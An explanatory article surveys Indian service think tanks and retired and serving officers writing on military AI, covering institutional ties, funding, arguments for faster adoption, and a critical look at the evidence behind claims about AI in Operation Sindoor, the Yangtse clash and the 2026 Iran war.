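# Indian service think tanks and retired officers on military AI

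## Who are the Indian officers and institutes writing about military AI?

Much of India's professional writing on military artificial intelligence (AI) comes from four New Delhi institutes with close ties to the armed forces: the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS) and the United Service Institution of India (USI). Their writers are mostly retired officers, serving officers and civilian researchers. They write about software that interprets sensor data, proposes targets or advises commanders, and they disagree about how fast India should adopt it and how much to trust it. None of the four institutes makes policy, but some policymakers sit on their boards.

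### The four institutes

MP-IDSA is the closest to government and the most open about its ties, which it details in *Right to Information Act 2005* (2026), a disclosure under India's freedom-of-information law. A defence minister, Yashwantrao Chavan, initiated its creation, and it became a registered society on 11 November 1965. The Ministry of Defence funds it through a lump-sum grant. The current defence minister, Rajnath Singh, is its president, and the Defence Secretary and the Foreign Secretary sit on its executive council by right of office. The members elect most of the other councillors for two-year terms. The institute nonetheless describes itself as autonomous and non-partisan. It says its researchers come from universities, the forces and the civil service. They publish journals, monographs, briefs and books, and the institute also trains civilian and military officers. The Pioneer's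 anniversary column, *The Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses at 60*, praises its ideas but complains of a "persistent absence of quantitative rigour", a criticism relevant to its writing on the speed and accuracy of machines.

The Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS) is the Army's counterpart. Its *About Us* page calls it independent but also places it "under the aegis of Indian Army", and it's not obvious how the two descriptions fit together. Legally, it is a registered society with members, a board of governors and an executive council. A November 2020 government release, published by Indigenous Herald as *Army Chief lauds Centre for Land Warfare Studies* (2020), dates its start to 2005 and names the Army chief of the day as its patron. CLAWS runs the Army's flagship international seminar, the Chanakya Defence Dialogue, and publishes a twice-yearly journal, short issue briefs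 and a series of longer studies called Manekshaw Papers.

CAPSS, founded in 2001, does the same work for air power. It was called the Centre for Air Power Studies until 25 July 2025, so older papers use the abbreviation CAPS. CAPSS describes the trust that governs it as independent and non-governmental, but the Vice Chief of the Air Staff and the defence ministry's finance secretary are trustees because of their posts, and the Chief of the Air Staff is an adviser for the same reason. Another adviser, C. G. Krishnadas Nair, once chaired the state aircraft maker HAL and is president of SIATI, an aerospace industry association. The research staff at CAPSS are retired and serving officers from all three services, academics and former diplomats.

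The USI is by far the oldest. Colonel Charles MacGregor founded it in 1870 to further knowledge of the "art, science and literature" of the defence services, and its members are officers. The contents list in United Service Institution of India's *USI Journal October-December 2025* (2025) gives a fair idea of who writes for it. Of the seventeen items, excluding two editorial notes, retired officers wrote seven alone and one with a civilian. Four are by people listed with a rank but not marked "Retd", and civilians wrote the other five. One of the retired officers, Colonel Vikas Yadav, wrote about machine soldiers. The institution has also published a monograph, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, which covers the international debate on autonomous weapons before it turns to India.

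Of the four institutes, only MP-IDSA names its funder in these descriptions, so it can safely be called "government-funded". Using that label for the other three would be a guess. CLAWS and CAPSS do state their own ties to the armed services.

### What a paper can represent

Pradhan's *The First AI War* (2026), a commentary on the American and Israeli war against Iran, carries a disclaimer from MP-IDSA that the views are the author's and not necessarily those of the institute or the Government of India. CAPSS attached a similar disclaimer to Mohan's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2026), but it mentions only CAPSS, not the government. CLAWS went furthest, telling readers of Jadhav's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Army* (2021) not to cite the contents as the view or policy of the government, the ministry or CLAWS, and adding that the author had worked from open sources.

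The remark about open sources probably matters more than the legal wording. An officer who works from published material knows about as much about a foreign system as a well-read civilian. Mohan, for example, writes that Maven, an American targeting system built by the software company Palantir, cut the time needed to identify a target to under a minute. He cites a post on its author's own website. Mohan's rank doesn't make that figure more reliable, but he can draw on his career when he writes about training commanders or the habits of a staff.

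It therefore helps to know whether an author is retired or still serving. Mohan, a retired air vice marshal, has long experience and no superior to please, but he may not have seen any current system. Colonel Ajinkya Jadhav's paper lists him without "Retd", as a senior fellow at CLAWS who had commanded a parachute battalion. A serving officer like him is closer to present needs, but he also has promotions ahead of him, which is a reason to be careful in interpreting what he leaves out. Serving officers also publish elsewhere. Vikramaditya (2026), a paper by a navy captain, was published by a maritime think tank outside the four.

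Civilian researchers lack the authority of military rank but have fewer reasons to avoid criticising a service. The clearest example is Kartik Bommakanti of the Observer Research Foundation, a civilian think tank. In *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, Bommakanti (2021) criticised the Army's doctrine for a "conceptual muddle" about AI and accused all the services of "historical amnesia". The paper appeared in the CLAWS Journal, which suggests that an Army-sponsored centre doesn't print only what the Army wants to hear. However, one article can't settle how free these journals are, and an outsider may get more latitude than a serving major.

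The fourth kind is industry guests, who appear at events as well as in print. IANS's *Air Marshal Tejinder Singh stresses AI-linked operational preparedness* (2026) reported that officers, academics and company experts spoke at "AI vs AI", a military seminar in Pune in November 2026, where firms also showed their products. Industry guests may know the technology better than anyone else at such events, but they also have something to sell, so a speaker's employer is the first thing to check when the advice is to buy faster.

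### The official bodies and the 100 crore rupees

These authors address a small set of official bodies. In early 2018 the Ministry of Defence set up a task force on AI under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata Sons conglomerate. According to a ministerial reply carried by 5 Dariya News, the task force reported that June and recommended a high-level council and an agency to carry out projects. The ministry created both on 8 February 2019 through its order *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019).

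The Defence AI Council is the senior of the two. The defence minister chairs it, and its members include the three service chiefs, the Defence Secretary, the head of the state defence research organisation and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, with places for industry and academia. It gives strategic direction, resolves data-sharing problems and reviews whether the forces use AI safely and ethically. Under the order, it meets twice a year, which is infrequent given these duties.

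The Defence AI Project Agency handles the day-to-day work. It chooses common technical standards, ranks proposed uses, releases money as projects reach milestones and sets policy on intellectual property. The Secretary for Defence Production, the official in charge of making equipment, heads the agency, and the services that will use the equipment are members.

The Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the Army, Navy and Air Force, has a seat on both. In October 2026, the same year as a tri-service AI policy, it also signed its own agreement with the Indian AI company Sarvam, covering applications, research, training and decision support, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026).

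Secondary accounts disagree about the agency's funding. *Integrating AI in India's Defence Sector* (Thakur, 2024) puts it at 100 crore rupees (one billion rupees, or about $12 million) over five years. That is too low, because the ministry's order allots the agency 100 crore "each year for next 5 years", or 500 crore in all. A minister gave parliament the same yearly figure in a reply published as the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022).

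Under the order, each service headquarters was also to earmark another 100 crore a year from its own budget for AI applications. With three services, that brings the plan to 400 crore a year, or 2,000 crore over the five years. The task force had asked for 1,000 crore a year, according to Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*, so the ministry granted two-fifths of the request and left the services to find three-quarters of that. These figures are allocations and don't show what anyone spent. The five-year period ended around 2024.

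The minister told parliament in the same 2022 reply that state-owned defence companies had completed 40 of 70 planned AI projects. He didn't say how many had reached a unit in the field.

### From a drone image to a commander's decision

The authors discuss three main uses of AI: surveillance, targeting and command. They are easiest to understand by following a single picture.

One military use of AI is surveillance, part of what soldiers call ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance). For example, a drone films a mountain road, and an image-recognition program marks one shape in the video as a probable missile launcher. The program does this by comparing the video with patterns of shape and shading it learned from a large collection of labelled pictures, some of them showing military vehicles. This mainly saves an analyst from watching six hours of empty road to find the ten seconds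 that matter. Mohan describes the original purpose of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017, in similar terms.

Other software then fixes the launcher's coordinates and checks the sighting against radar, intercepted radio traffic or the previous day's images. The result goes into a common operating picture, a shared display of where friendly and hostile forces are. Jadhav gives the example of an experimental US Army system in which networked air and ground vehicles identify and locate objects, build such a picture together and pass on target data for use in recommendations.

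Targeting starts once somebody considers attacking the launcher. Pradhan lists the steps as identifying the target, running simulations, estimating damage, assigning a weapon and carrying out the mission. The sequence from finding a target to checking the result of the strike is called the kill chain. Pradhan writes that it used to take weeks or months of human deliberation. Software can now rank the launcher against other possible targets, estimate who is standing near it and suggest which weapon would reach it in time. Photographs don't show some of the facts that matter most, such as whether the building beside the road is still a barracks.

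Finally, the matter reaches a commander, usually through a decision support system, which is software that sorts information and recommends actions while the decision formally stays with a person. The system might present an artillery strike now, an air strike in twenty minutes, or continued surveillance as options. The commander picks one or asks for another look.

The recognition program produced a probability, perhaps 70 per cent, that the shape was a launcher, but the commander may see only a red symbol like every other red symbol on the map. Unless the designers pass the uncertainty from each stage to the next, the commander, who has the authority to decide, can't see how weak the original identification was.

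The three uses also overlap more than their labels suggest. Jadhav writes that Maven's analysis of drone video improves a force's awareness and that armed drones could use the same data to detect and destroy a target, though he adds that humans keep ultimate control. Both uses rely on the same recognition software, so approving it for surveillance also puts much of a targeting system in place. Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, a study for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), discuss the ethics phase by phase, starting with data collection and intelligence. That seems the right place to start, since errors there affect every later phase.

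### How the writing grew

Reichberg and Roy (2024) surveyed this literature in *Artificial Intelligence and the Indian Armed Forces*, also for PRIO. They write that Indian ministries, civilian think tanks and officers began writing about machine intelligence in the 2010s. Their sources include ministry reports, service doctrine and professional journals, and they name the USI, MP-IDSA and CLAWS among the forums for the discussion.

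In March 2018, the year of the task force, Reddy (2018), a civilian analyst at Carnegie India, argued in *How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* that the quarrel over "killer robots" was drawing attention away from many non-lethal uses. By 2021 officers were cataloguing applications. Jadhav's paper goes through the American, Chinese, Russian and Israeli militaries before it reaches a plan for the Indian Army, an order that reflects the fact that most of the working examples were foreign.

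In the same year, Bommakanti objected that India already had more AI than its military doctrine reflected. He found that the Army's land warfare doctrine treated AI as a future technology and that the Air Force and Navy doctrines did not mention it, though all three services were flying drones. His argument depends heavily on how AI is defined. He includes a radio-controlled target drone from the early 1970s because it flew on autopilot, and by that definition much old equipment qualifies. If AI means software that learns from data, the gap he found between doctrine and practice is much narrower. He partly concedes this when he writes that the real issue is how far machine learning has spread through the forces.

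By 2026 the authors could use actual wars as cases. Pradhan and Mohan both focused on the Iran campaign, and Mohan also cited Operation Sindoor, the May 2025 strikes on Pakistan, as India's first acknowledged use of AI in targeting.

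## Why do they want faster adoption, and how would they organise it?

The case for speed is easiest to find in the paper Mohan wrote for CAPSS in May 2026. It runs roughly like this:

1. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has organised its whole modernisation around AI and draws on companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to do it.
2. Pakistan is gaining military AI too, apparently with Chinese help, so India faces the problem on two fronts.
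3. India takes five to seven years to buy a major system, while AI and drones change much faster.
4. So India must bring AI into its forces urgently, and must reorganise and retrain them to do it.

Mohan illustrates the delay with a system that is meant to counter the PLA of 2024 but, he says, will arrive in 2030. By his figures, a purchase takes five to seven years, so one begun in 2024 would arrive between 2029 and 2031. If drone makers brought out a clearly better generation every two years, two would have appeared by 2029 and three by 2031, and the Indian unit would receive equipment designed for an outdated threat.

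The argument for faster adoption also depends on quickly bought systems working well enough to be worth having. Mohan seems aware of this. He asks for integration that is "urgent yet rigorous" and wants oversight in place before capability grows, including two-step human approval of targets that AI proposes.

Lieutenant General Raj Shukla (Retd) is blunter. In remarks carried by Aviation & Defence Universe, he listed the Ukrainians, Americans and Chinese and asked "why can't we do AI?" He cites the front line in Ukraine, where he says surveillance drones detect moving infantry within three minutes and the infantry is destroyed within seven. His argument doesn't depend on what China or Pakistan has. However, cheap drones with human pilots could account for much of the speed he describes. Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, a serving officer who heads the Strategic Forces Command, is also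 impatient. He said of AI in NDTV's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), "We have to imbibe it now".

### The evidence on China and Pakistan

There is little doubt about what China intends. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes a military and defence industry organised around military-civil fusion, the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It's harder to find out what the PLA can do today. In *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Simulation* (2026), a CLAWS brief, Singh, a serving infantry colonel, lists Chinese stealth drones, an underwater vehicle and old J-7 and J-8 fighters that China is converting to fly autonomously. He concedes that little information is available on command systems, and relies there on a Georgetown University analysis of the PLA's requests to industry in 2023 and 2024. Those requests show what the PLA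 wanted to buy, which may differ from what it has.

Lee's 2023 study, *Overtaking on the Curve?*, reported that most Chinese and many foreign analysts thought the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI. It was still struggling with the institutional reforms it needed to use AI in current operations. That judgement is three years old and may well be out of date. But even if it is still correct, Mohan's argument mostly holds, because a country that needs five to seven years to buy something has to plan for what its opponent will have by then.

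The evidence for a Pakistani threat is much weaker. Mohan writes that Pakistan's Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) is passing AI capabilities to the country's military, and that Pakistan "appeared to receive" live satellite intelligence and AI-backed targeting support through it during Operation Sindoor. His source for CENTAIC's role is a report by the news channel Times Now, with a headline questioning whether China has an "invisible hand" in it. For the targeting support, he cites an August 2025 article on the Indian web portal Sify, with a title about India's lack of home-grown AI. Neither source is an official document or a technical investigation. The word "appeared" is a fair hedge, but Mohan drops it in his conclusion and presents CENTAIC as half of a "two-front AI threat".

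Official Indian statements don't go as far. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during the operation, spoke of "both overt and covert support from China to Pakistan", but he didn't specify AI there. The Press Information Bureau described hardware, namely Chinese-supplied air defences and the remains of Chinese PL-15 missiles. In June 2026, Bhattacharjya published an interview in *Op Sindoor* under a headline saying that Pakistan was "completely blind". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Pakistan having live satellite intelligence and machine-assisted targeting. The headline may be a boast, or Pakistan may have received help and used it badly. On this evidence, the AI targeting claim could be true but is still an allegation, and India shouldn't base its buying schedule on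 it.

### Where the delay lies

Mohan takes the five-to-seven-year figure from a trade bulletin's article about drones at high altitude. The figure applies to the standard route for capital purchases, but AI is mostly software. Jadhav made this point in 2021, noting that the Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020 already had a separate chapter for information and communication systems, and that senior Army commanders could start small projects with their own special financial powers. He saw the obstacle as the mindset of procurement officials, who were used to machines that stay the same after delivery, whereas software keeps changing for as long as anyone uses it.

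Operation Sindoor offers one example of the Army updating software quickly. According to The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, the Army modified its home-grown application for collating electronic intelligence "in record time" while the operation was under way. The slow cycle still applies to the drones, radars and data centres that the software depends on, so the delay is mainly in hardware.

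Mohan names three gaps: dependence on foreign technology, fragmentation between the services and slow procurement. His recommendations cover the first two and education, but offer no remedy for slow procurement. Singh calls for AI to enter service on "a set time table" but gives no dates. Of the three officers, only Jadhav says which existing powers and procedures could speed up adoption.

### A joint cell, common data and different officers

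Mohan wants the Army, Navy and Air Force to staff a standing AI "fusion cell" together, record their data in the same way, and agree on one doctrine for autonomous targeting and formal rules about who answers for what AI does. These proposals take up one sentence of his paper, with a footnote to a 2023 brief by D. S. Hooda for the Delhi Policy Group. Mohan doesn't say who would command the cell, how large it would be, or how it would relate to the Defence AI Project Agency, which has had the job of choosing common technical standards since 2019. He also doesn't explain why a new cell would do better if the agency hasn't done that job.

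Suppose an Army radar operator logs a truck by map grid and Indian time, and an Air Force drone logs the same truck by latitude, longitude and Greenwich time. Software that can't reconcile the two entries may count two trucks, and software trained on thousands of such records will learn the same mistake. Common standards prevent this before training starts, and a permanent cell would have the staff to maintain them when a service buys a new sensor. Singh also wants common systems for all three services and sets what amount to two acceptance tests. An Army drone should be able to relay to an Air Force base station, and a foot patrol should be able to receive pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft overhead.

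On education, Mohan wants officers to get into the habit of questioning AI output and demanding several analyses before they decide, at a much faster pace than today. This is sensible, but his evidence is weak. He writes that the Iran campaign of 2026 exposed a gap between the technology and its operators' training, but the article he cites is from February 2025, a year before that war. Singh is concerned about a shortage of people who can run and repair the machines. He proposes technically trained recruits, new syllabuses and short-term service for highly qualified specialists.

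Jadhav's 2021 road map is far more detailed than either, though parts of it are now out of date. He wanted the Army to write a strategy for disruptive technologies, with a five-year budget. He also wanted it to set up an AI centre within its existing structures to bring together researchers, industry and users. An "Army Cloud" would hold the data, with a separate section for classified material. Field formations would process their own data until the cloud was ready. Developers would start with small modules for tasks such as predicting vehicle breakdowns or helping robots deal with roadside bombs. They would test these as prototypes and join them up later.

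He proposed trying out the surveillance and decision modules along the Line of Control with Pakistan, because the Army had three decades of experience there. His best argument is that staff officers take years of local knowledge with them when they move to a new posting, and a model trained on the old reports might keep some of it. He admitted that most of the records were documents, slides and other unstructured files, and that much of the older data wasn't digital. He also wanted work on human-level and superhuman AI to start at once, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to start small.

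Part of this now exists in some form. The Army opened an AI Research and Incubation Centre in Bengaluru in December 2024, and The Tribune also reported dedicated AI cells and a single Army platform under development for operations, intelligence, logistics and training. It is unknown whether Jadhav's paper influenced any of these.

They are also Army projects, so they do not reduce the fragmentation between the services. Jadhav complained in 2021 that the three services were working in "independent silos". Lieutenant Colonel Inderjeet Balotia, in the winter journal of CLAWS (2025), listed "service-centric mindsets" and slow absorption of technology among India's weaknesses. Singh and Mohan repeated the complaint in 2026. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on the same small literature (Mohan's source for the silos is a think-tank commentary). But three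 of the four were serving officers when they wrote and would have noticed if the problem had gone away.

### Bhardwaj's smaller tools

Brigadier Pawan Bhardwaj studied AI at the tactical level, among the units that do the fighting, in his research at the United Service Institution of India (USI). He began by surveying nine militaries. His main lesson, according to *Brig Pawan Bhardwaj's First Scholars Presentation*, the USI's report on his September 2023 talk, was that users and developers should design each tool together. They should define its output "well before" development begins, and the soldiers should put effort into cleaning up the data.

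For example, a company commander might want to know whether anyone has driven along a particular track overnight. A modest image-comparison program on a rugged computer can provide a yes or no with two pictures. Bhardwaj favours this kind of edge computing, in which data is processed close to the sensor, partly because it keeps working when the link to a central cloud fails. By his final talk, he was recommending "judicious" adoption and cost-effective replacements for outdated software, according to the United Service Institution of India's summary, *Final Scholars Presentation Brig Pawan Bhardwaj, YSM Senior Research Fellow*. He also warned of data poisoning, in which an enemy inserts false examples into a system's training data.

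The main advantage of Bhardwaj's approach is that people can check whether a tool works. A team that has written down what the output should be can count how often the program gets it right, which is much harder to do for a "joint AI operations architecture". The drawback is that many useful small tools can become separate silos. Bhardwaj mentions interoperability, but tools from different services won't work together unless somebody has the authority to impose a standard on all of them, which is the strongest reason to want something like Mohan's cell. Jadhav, who called the small modules "low-hanging fruits", also expected the trouble to come when the Army tried to join them.

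### Has doctrine caught up?

In 2021 Bommakanti found that service doctrine barely mentioned AI, although by his broad definition the forces were already using it. The joint doctrine, which is supposed to cover all three services, didn't mention it at all. The doctrines' age partly explains this. The Air Force doctrine he examined dated from 2012, the Navy's from 2016 and the Army's from 2018. He also pointed out that India tends to acquire capabilities before it sets out doctrine for them. It had a nuclear capability by about 1990, but published a draft nuclear doctrine only in 1999 and an official one in 2003.

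The silence has since ended. Sahni named individual AI systems to reporters in 2025, and a tri-service AI policy followed in 2026. But Balotia still listed the lack of a common warfighting doctrine in late 2025, at least for operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces, and Mohan was still asking for a joint doctrine on autonomous targeting in May 2026. Anyone who builds Mohan's cell before that doctrine exists will have to decide the cell's purpose as they go along.

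### The 94 per cent figure

The best-known number for Indian military AI comes from one officer, Sahni, who briefed reporters on 6 October 2025, five months after Operation Sindoor. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), ThePrint and The Tribune all covered that briefing, so their reports count as a single source. Sahni had been in charge of the systems he was praising.

He said the system was more than 94 per cent accurate in locating equipment and enabling targeting. The Army had stored 26 years of Pakistani radio emissions, together with the movements of each piece of equipment and the unit it belonged to. Software combined this history with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites to estimate where "a particular machine", such as a gun or a missile unit, would be on the border. The figure therefore seems to describe how often the Army located equipment, and The Tribune's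 headline wrongly presented it as a hit rate. The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* then repeated The Tribune's story. Mohan doesn't use the figure, but he cites the Defense Post article, listing Sahni as its author, for his statement that Sindoor was India's first acknowledged use of AI in targeting.

None of these reports gives a baseline. If experienced analysts with the same 26 years of records would have located 90 machines out of 100, the software added four. If they would have located 60, it added 34, and Sahni would be right to be pleased. The total number of guns also matters, because the accuracy figure doesn't show how many the system missed. If there were 200 guns near the border and the system proposed 100 locations, of which 94 were right, it would be 94 per cent accurate but would have missed 106 guns. The reports also leave out how close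 an estimate had to be to count as correct and how anyone checked it on the Pakistani side. If the guns rarely left their usual positions, even a simple system could score highly.

The briefing is better evidence about organisation. Sahni said the Army had brought together 23 applications and that the Navy and Air Force could use the same data. If that worked as he described, the services can share data when a war forces them to.

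### Who predicted the Chinese at Yangtse?

On 9 December 2022 Indian soldiers drove back a large PLA party at Yangtse, a ridge in Arunachal Pradesh. Rana, who commanded the corps responsible for the area, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that cheap, locally developed AI software had picked up early signs of the Chinese build-up (The Tribune, *AI Impact Summit*). "We could predict the time when they were coming towards us," he said at a Delhi seminar (The Week, *Secret weapons at the border*, 2026).

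U.S. News (2023) had earlier given another explanation, reporting in March 2023 that the United States gave India real-time details of Chinese positions and strength before the clash, including satellite imagery. Its main source, who was familiar with an American intelligence review, said the Indians "were waiting" because of that help. A 2020 agreement on sharing geospatial intelligence made such an exchange possible. Eastern Eye quoted the White House spokesman, John Kirby, as saying of the report, "No, I can't confirm that". Joshi, commenting on Rana's speech for the Observer Research Foundation, noted that people had previously assumed India was warned in advance.

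The Week's anonymous sources suggest a third possibility, that the Indians could see the Chinese troops coming. About 700 Chinese soldiers moved up from a new border village in two batches, and one source said their movements were easy to spot from the top of the ridge. The same source said that AI devices with facial recognition had identified every PLA soldier in the area over nearly two months. This capability differs from Rana's because identifying soldiers does not predict when they will attack. There were also warning signs that prediction software might use. Brigadier Anshuman Narang (Retd) told the magazine that Chinese commercial satellites had photographed Yangtse 450 times in 30 days, far more than usual.

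These accounts can all be true, since American imagery could have gone into Indian software while a sentry watched the same column through binoculars. But then it's unclear how much the software contributed, and the public record of the clash is poor even on casualties. Fox News reported 22 Chinese injured, while The Week reports 45 wounded and two later deaths.

Rana's claim deserves some weight because he was in command and presumably saw the forecasts. But he made it more than three years later, at a summit devoted to promoting AI. The Army could make the claim much stronger by releasing the software's dated warnings from October to December 2022, including any false alarms. The false alarms matter because a program that predicted an attack every week that autumn would eventually have been right.

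## How much of surveillance, targeting and command would they leave to machines?

According to Rana, the software at Yangtse gave a warning and the commanders decided how to respond. The Indian authors are generally comfortable with that arrangement. They are more cautious about software that recommends targets, and most of those who write about autonomous weapons want a person to keep some control over the attack. Several of them describe that control in phrases that could mean very different things in practice, so it is less clear how much they want.

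### Watching and warning

The least controversial use of machines is to watch for threats and raise an alarm. Mohan gives two Israeli examples from the 2026 war against Iran. A system called Rom issued continuous alerts about hostile drones, and a platform called National Message predicted where fragments of intercepted missiles would fall so that the authorities could warn people there. Software can reasonably do this without waiting for an officer, because a delay may kill people, while a false alarm only sends them to a shelter unnecessarily.

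According to Oneindia, robot sentries have stood on the Line of Control since 2023, strictly under human direction, and have reduced infiltration attempts by about 15 per cent. That figure needs much more support. Only detected attempts are counted, so sentries that detect more should raise the count, at least at first. A lower count could mean that the robots deter infiltrators, or that infiltrators have found routes the robots don't cover. Snowfall and ordinary patrolling, which vary from year to year, could also affect the count. Comparing sectors with and without robot sentries over the same months would help to separate these causes.

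Surveillance software also has more control than it seems to. If a program marks six hours of drone video as empty road, no analyst watches it, so nobody can correct a mistake. People notice false alarms because they have to deal with them, but they may never learn of a missed launcher. A unit could check for misses with fairly little effort by having an analyst watch a random sample of the rejected video.

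### Advice to a commander

In February 2026 Lieutenant General Shinghal asked which decisions must stay with commanders and which the forces could hand to algorithms. According to Business Standard (2026), he answered that human judgment, moral responsibility and command authority remain paramount however accurate the algorithms become. Rediff's *AI in Defence* quotes him (as "Singhal") saying that power must be "governed by restraint". These principles are hard to dispute, but a staff officer couldn't use them to decide whether software may reroute a supply convoy or lower the priority of a patrol's report, and a mistake over the report could lose a battle.

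Sujan Chinoy of MP-IDSA told a security forum in China in September 2026 that states should set norms for military AI during research and defence planning, before the systems reach a battlefield, according to Business Standard's *Global norms for military AI needed before battlefield deployment* (2026). He was also concerned that AI leaves less time for decisions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). Design matters here because it determines whether a commander can see how uncertain the software's assessment of a target was.

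A USI paper by Pawan Anand, a retired major general, and Ashish Nagaich, a serving signals colonel, gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong between a commander and a machine (Anand and Nagaich, 2026). They describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and the opposite problem, in which operators distrust the system so much that they keep overriding it and lose its benefits. Short postings make both problems worse, since an officer may leave just as he is learning when the software tends to be wrong.

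Anand and Nagaich are less convincing when they write that armies are now using a probabilistic technology to get definite results for the first time. Gunners have always done this. Shells scatter around the aiming point, so a battery fires enough of them to make a hit likely. The important difference is that a gunner can look up the scatter in a table, whereas a recognition program's error rate may jump when the enemy starts using new camouflage nets. Anand and Nagaich cover this under "algorithmic brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions differ even slightly from its training data.

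### Two approvals for every target

Software that proposes targets has more influence over who dies, even if a person formally decides. Mohan writes that in the Iran war an Israeli system called Tashan located missile launch points in real time so that Israel could hit the launchers before they moved. An officer who stops to check such a recommendation may lose the target.

Mohan's remedy is to require "structured, two-step human authorisation" before any target proposed by AI is attacked. He wants this to be a binding standard that the tempo of operations must not override. He doesn't say who the two people would be or what each would check. A sensible version would have an intelligence officer confirm what the target is and a commander then decide whether to attack it.

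Mohan also wants rules of engagement, the orders on when the military may use force, to specify in advance where AI may generate targets by itself, where people must deliberate, and which categories of target are off limits to "AI-only recommendations". This last restriction would only forbid acting on the software's recommendation without other evidence, so a building in an excluded category could still become a target if an analyst or an informant supplied some. He leaves others to decide the categories.

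Two officers who both suffer from automation bias would still catch more errors than one if they made their mistakes independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An officer who catches 60 per cent of the errors lets 20 through. A second, equally good officer then catches 12 of those 20, leaving 8 wrong targets.

But the second officer's mistakes probably aren't independent of the first's, because he sees the same symbol on the same map and knows that a colleague has already approved it. If he catches only a fifth of what the first officer missed, 16 wrong targets remain, which is a small gain for twice the work. The second check could even make things worse. If the first officer relaxes because somebody else will check, and catches only 30 per cent of the errors, he passes 35 and the second officer reduces those to 28,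 which is more than one careful officer would have let through alone.

So the benefit depends on giving the two officers different information. The second officer could see the newest image and the original intelligence, but not the software's recommendation or the first officer's verdict. Trainers could also slip known false targets into exercises and count how many are approved. Mohan similarly asks officers to demand several analyses before deciding, but he treats this as a matter of education, not as part of the approval procedure. Anand and Nagaich want operators to be certified periodically, and a test with planted errors would fit well into that certification.

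### The evidence from the Iran war

Mohan and Pradhan both cite the Iran war as evidence that human checking is failing. Pradhan reports almost 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 5,500 in the first ten days, or about 75 an hour at the start and 23 an hour over the ten days. Mohan gives 41 missiles an hour for the first 24 hours, or about 980. The two opening figures are consistent only if the attack almost stopped after 12 hours or the sources were counting different things.

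Mohan also cites a preprint for the statement that Maven, the American targeting system, generated 3,000 targeting options a day, which he says made meaningful human review nearly impractical. Whether it did depends on the number of reviewers. If each option needs ten minutes, reviewing 3,000 takes 500 hours, which 63 officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Requiring two approvals for each option would take 125 officers. The United States could find that many people if it wanted to. Only the options that somebody intends to act on need full approval, and Pradhan's total averages 550 strikes a day. Ten minutes may be far too little for a target in a crowded city, but commanders can then add reviewers or order fewer strikes.

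The strike rate is also weak evidence of how long anyone thought about each target, because an attacker who chooses when to start a war can prepare the opening targets months ahead. Pradhan writes that the attacks came faster than "the speed of thought", but her leading example is the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which drew on years of footage from hacked cameras in Tehran.

Pradhan's most serious case is the strike at Minab on 28 February 2026, when a Tomahawk cruise missile reportedly hit near a girls' primary school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. She reports over 170 casualties, mostly children under 12, and Mohan says more than 175 civilians died. Pradhan writes that AI-driven identification "likely" failed to recognise the school as a separate building because the intelligence dated from 2016. Mohan also blames outdated mapping data and lists the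 strike among the problems AI causes, but he doesn't say that software picked the target.

Neither author cites an official inquiry that traces the decision through a targeting system. Pradhan's footnotes include an Al Jazeera investigation that called the targeting of the school likely "deliberate", which would be a different explanation. On this evidence, AI's role at Minab is an unproven inference.

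Old data would have misled people too. A human planner with a 2016 map would have seen one military compound, and so would a second officer checking the same map. Mohan's excluded categories would not have helped much either, because a ban on AI-only recommendations against schools works only if the database lists the building as a school. A rule about the age of the data might work better, such as requiring a new image before any strike on a site that nobody has re-examined for a year. Software could help with that, because it is good at comparing old and new images. AI may still have contributed at Minab by speeding up the work until nobody looked again, but showing this would require evidence about the people involved and how much time they had.

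Pradhan's battlefield example is weaker. On 1 March a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down three American F-15E jets, which she says "exemplifies" how drone swarms can overwhelm air defences. As she describes it, though, a pilot attacked friendly aircraft by mistake during a tense battle, which doesn't show a machine making a bad decision. If anything, it shows that people under pressure also misidentify targets, so any targeting software's error rate should be compared with that of the people it would assist or replace.

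### Weapons that attack without further approval

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Writers usually classify weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs approval before each attack, one with a human "on the loop" attacks unless somebody stops it, and one with a human "out of the loop" attacks without anyone being able to intervene.

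Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar, an early writer on the subject, wrote in a January 2018 paper for MP-IDSA that AI and robotics had reached an "inflection point" after decades of false starts and might bring a new revolution in military affairs. In his monograph on military AI, published by the United Service Institution of India, he explains how unpredictable technology complicates accountability and gives a roadmap for adopting AI faster through research, incentives for industry and reformed structures. His chapter in the 2024 collection *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and the Future of Warfare* has the same title as the MP-IDSA paper.

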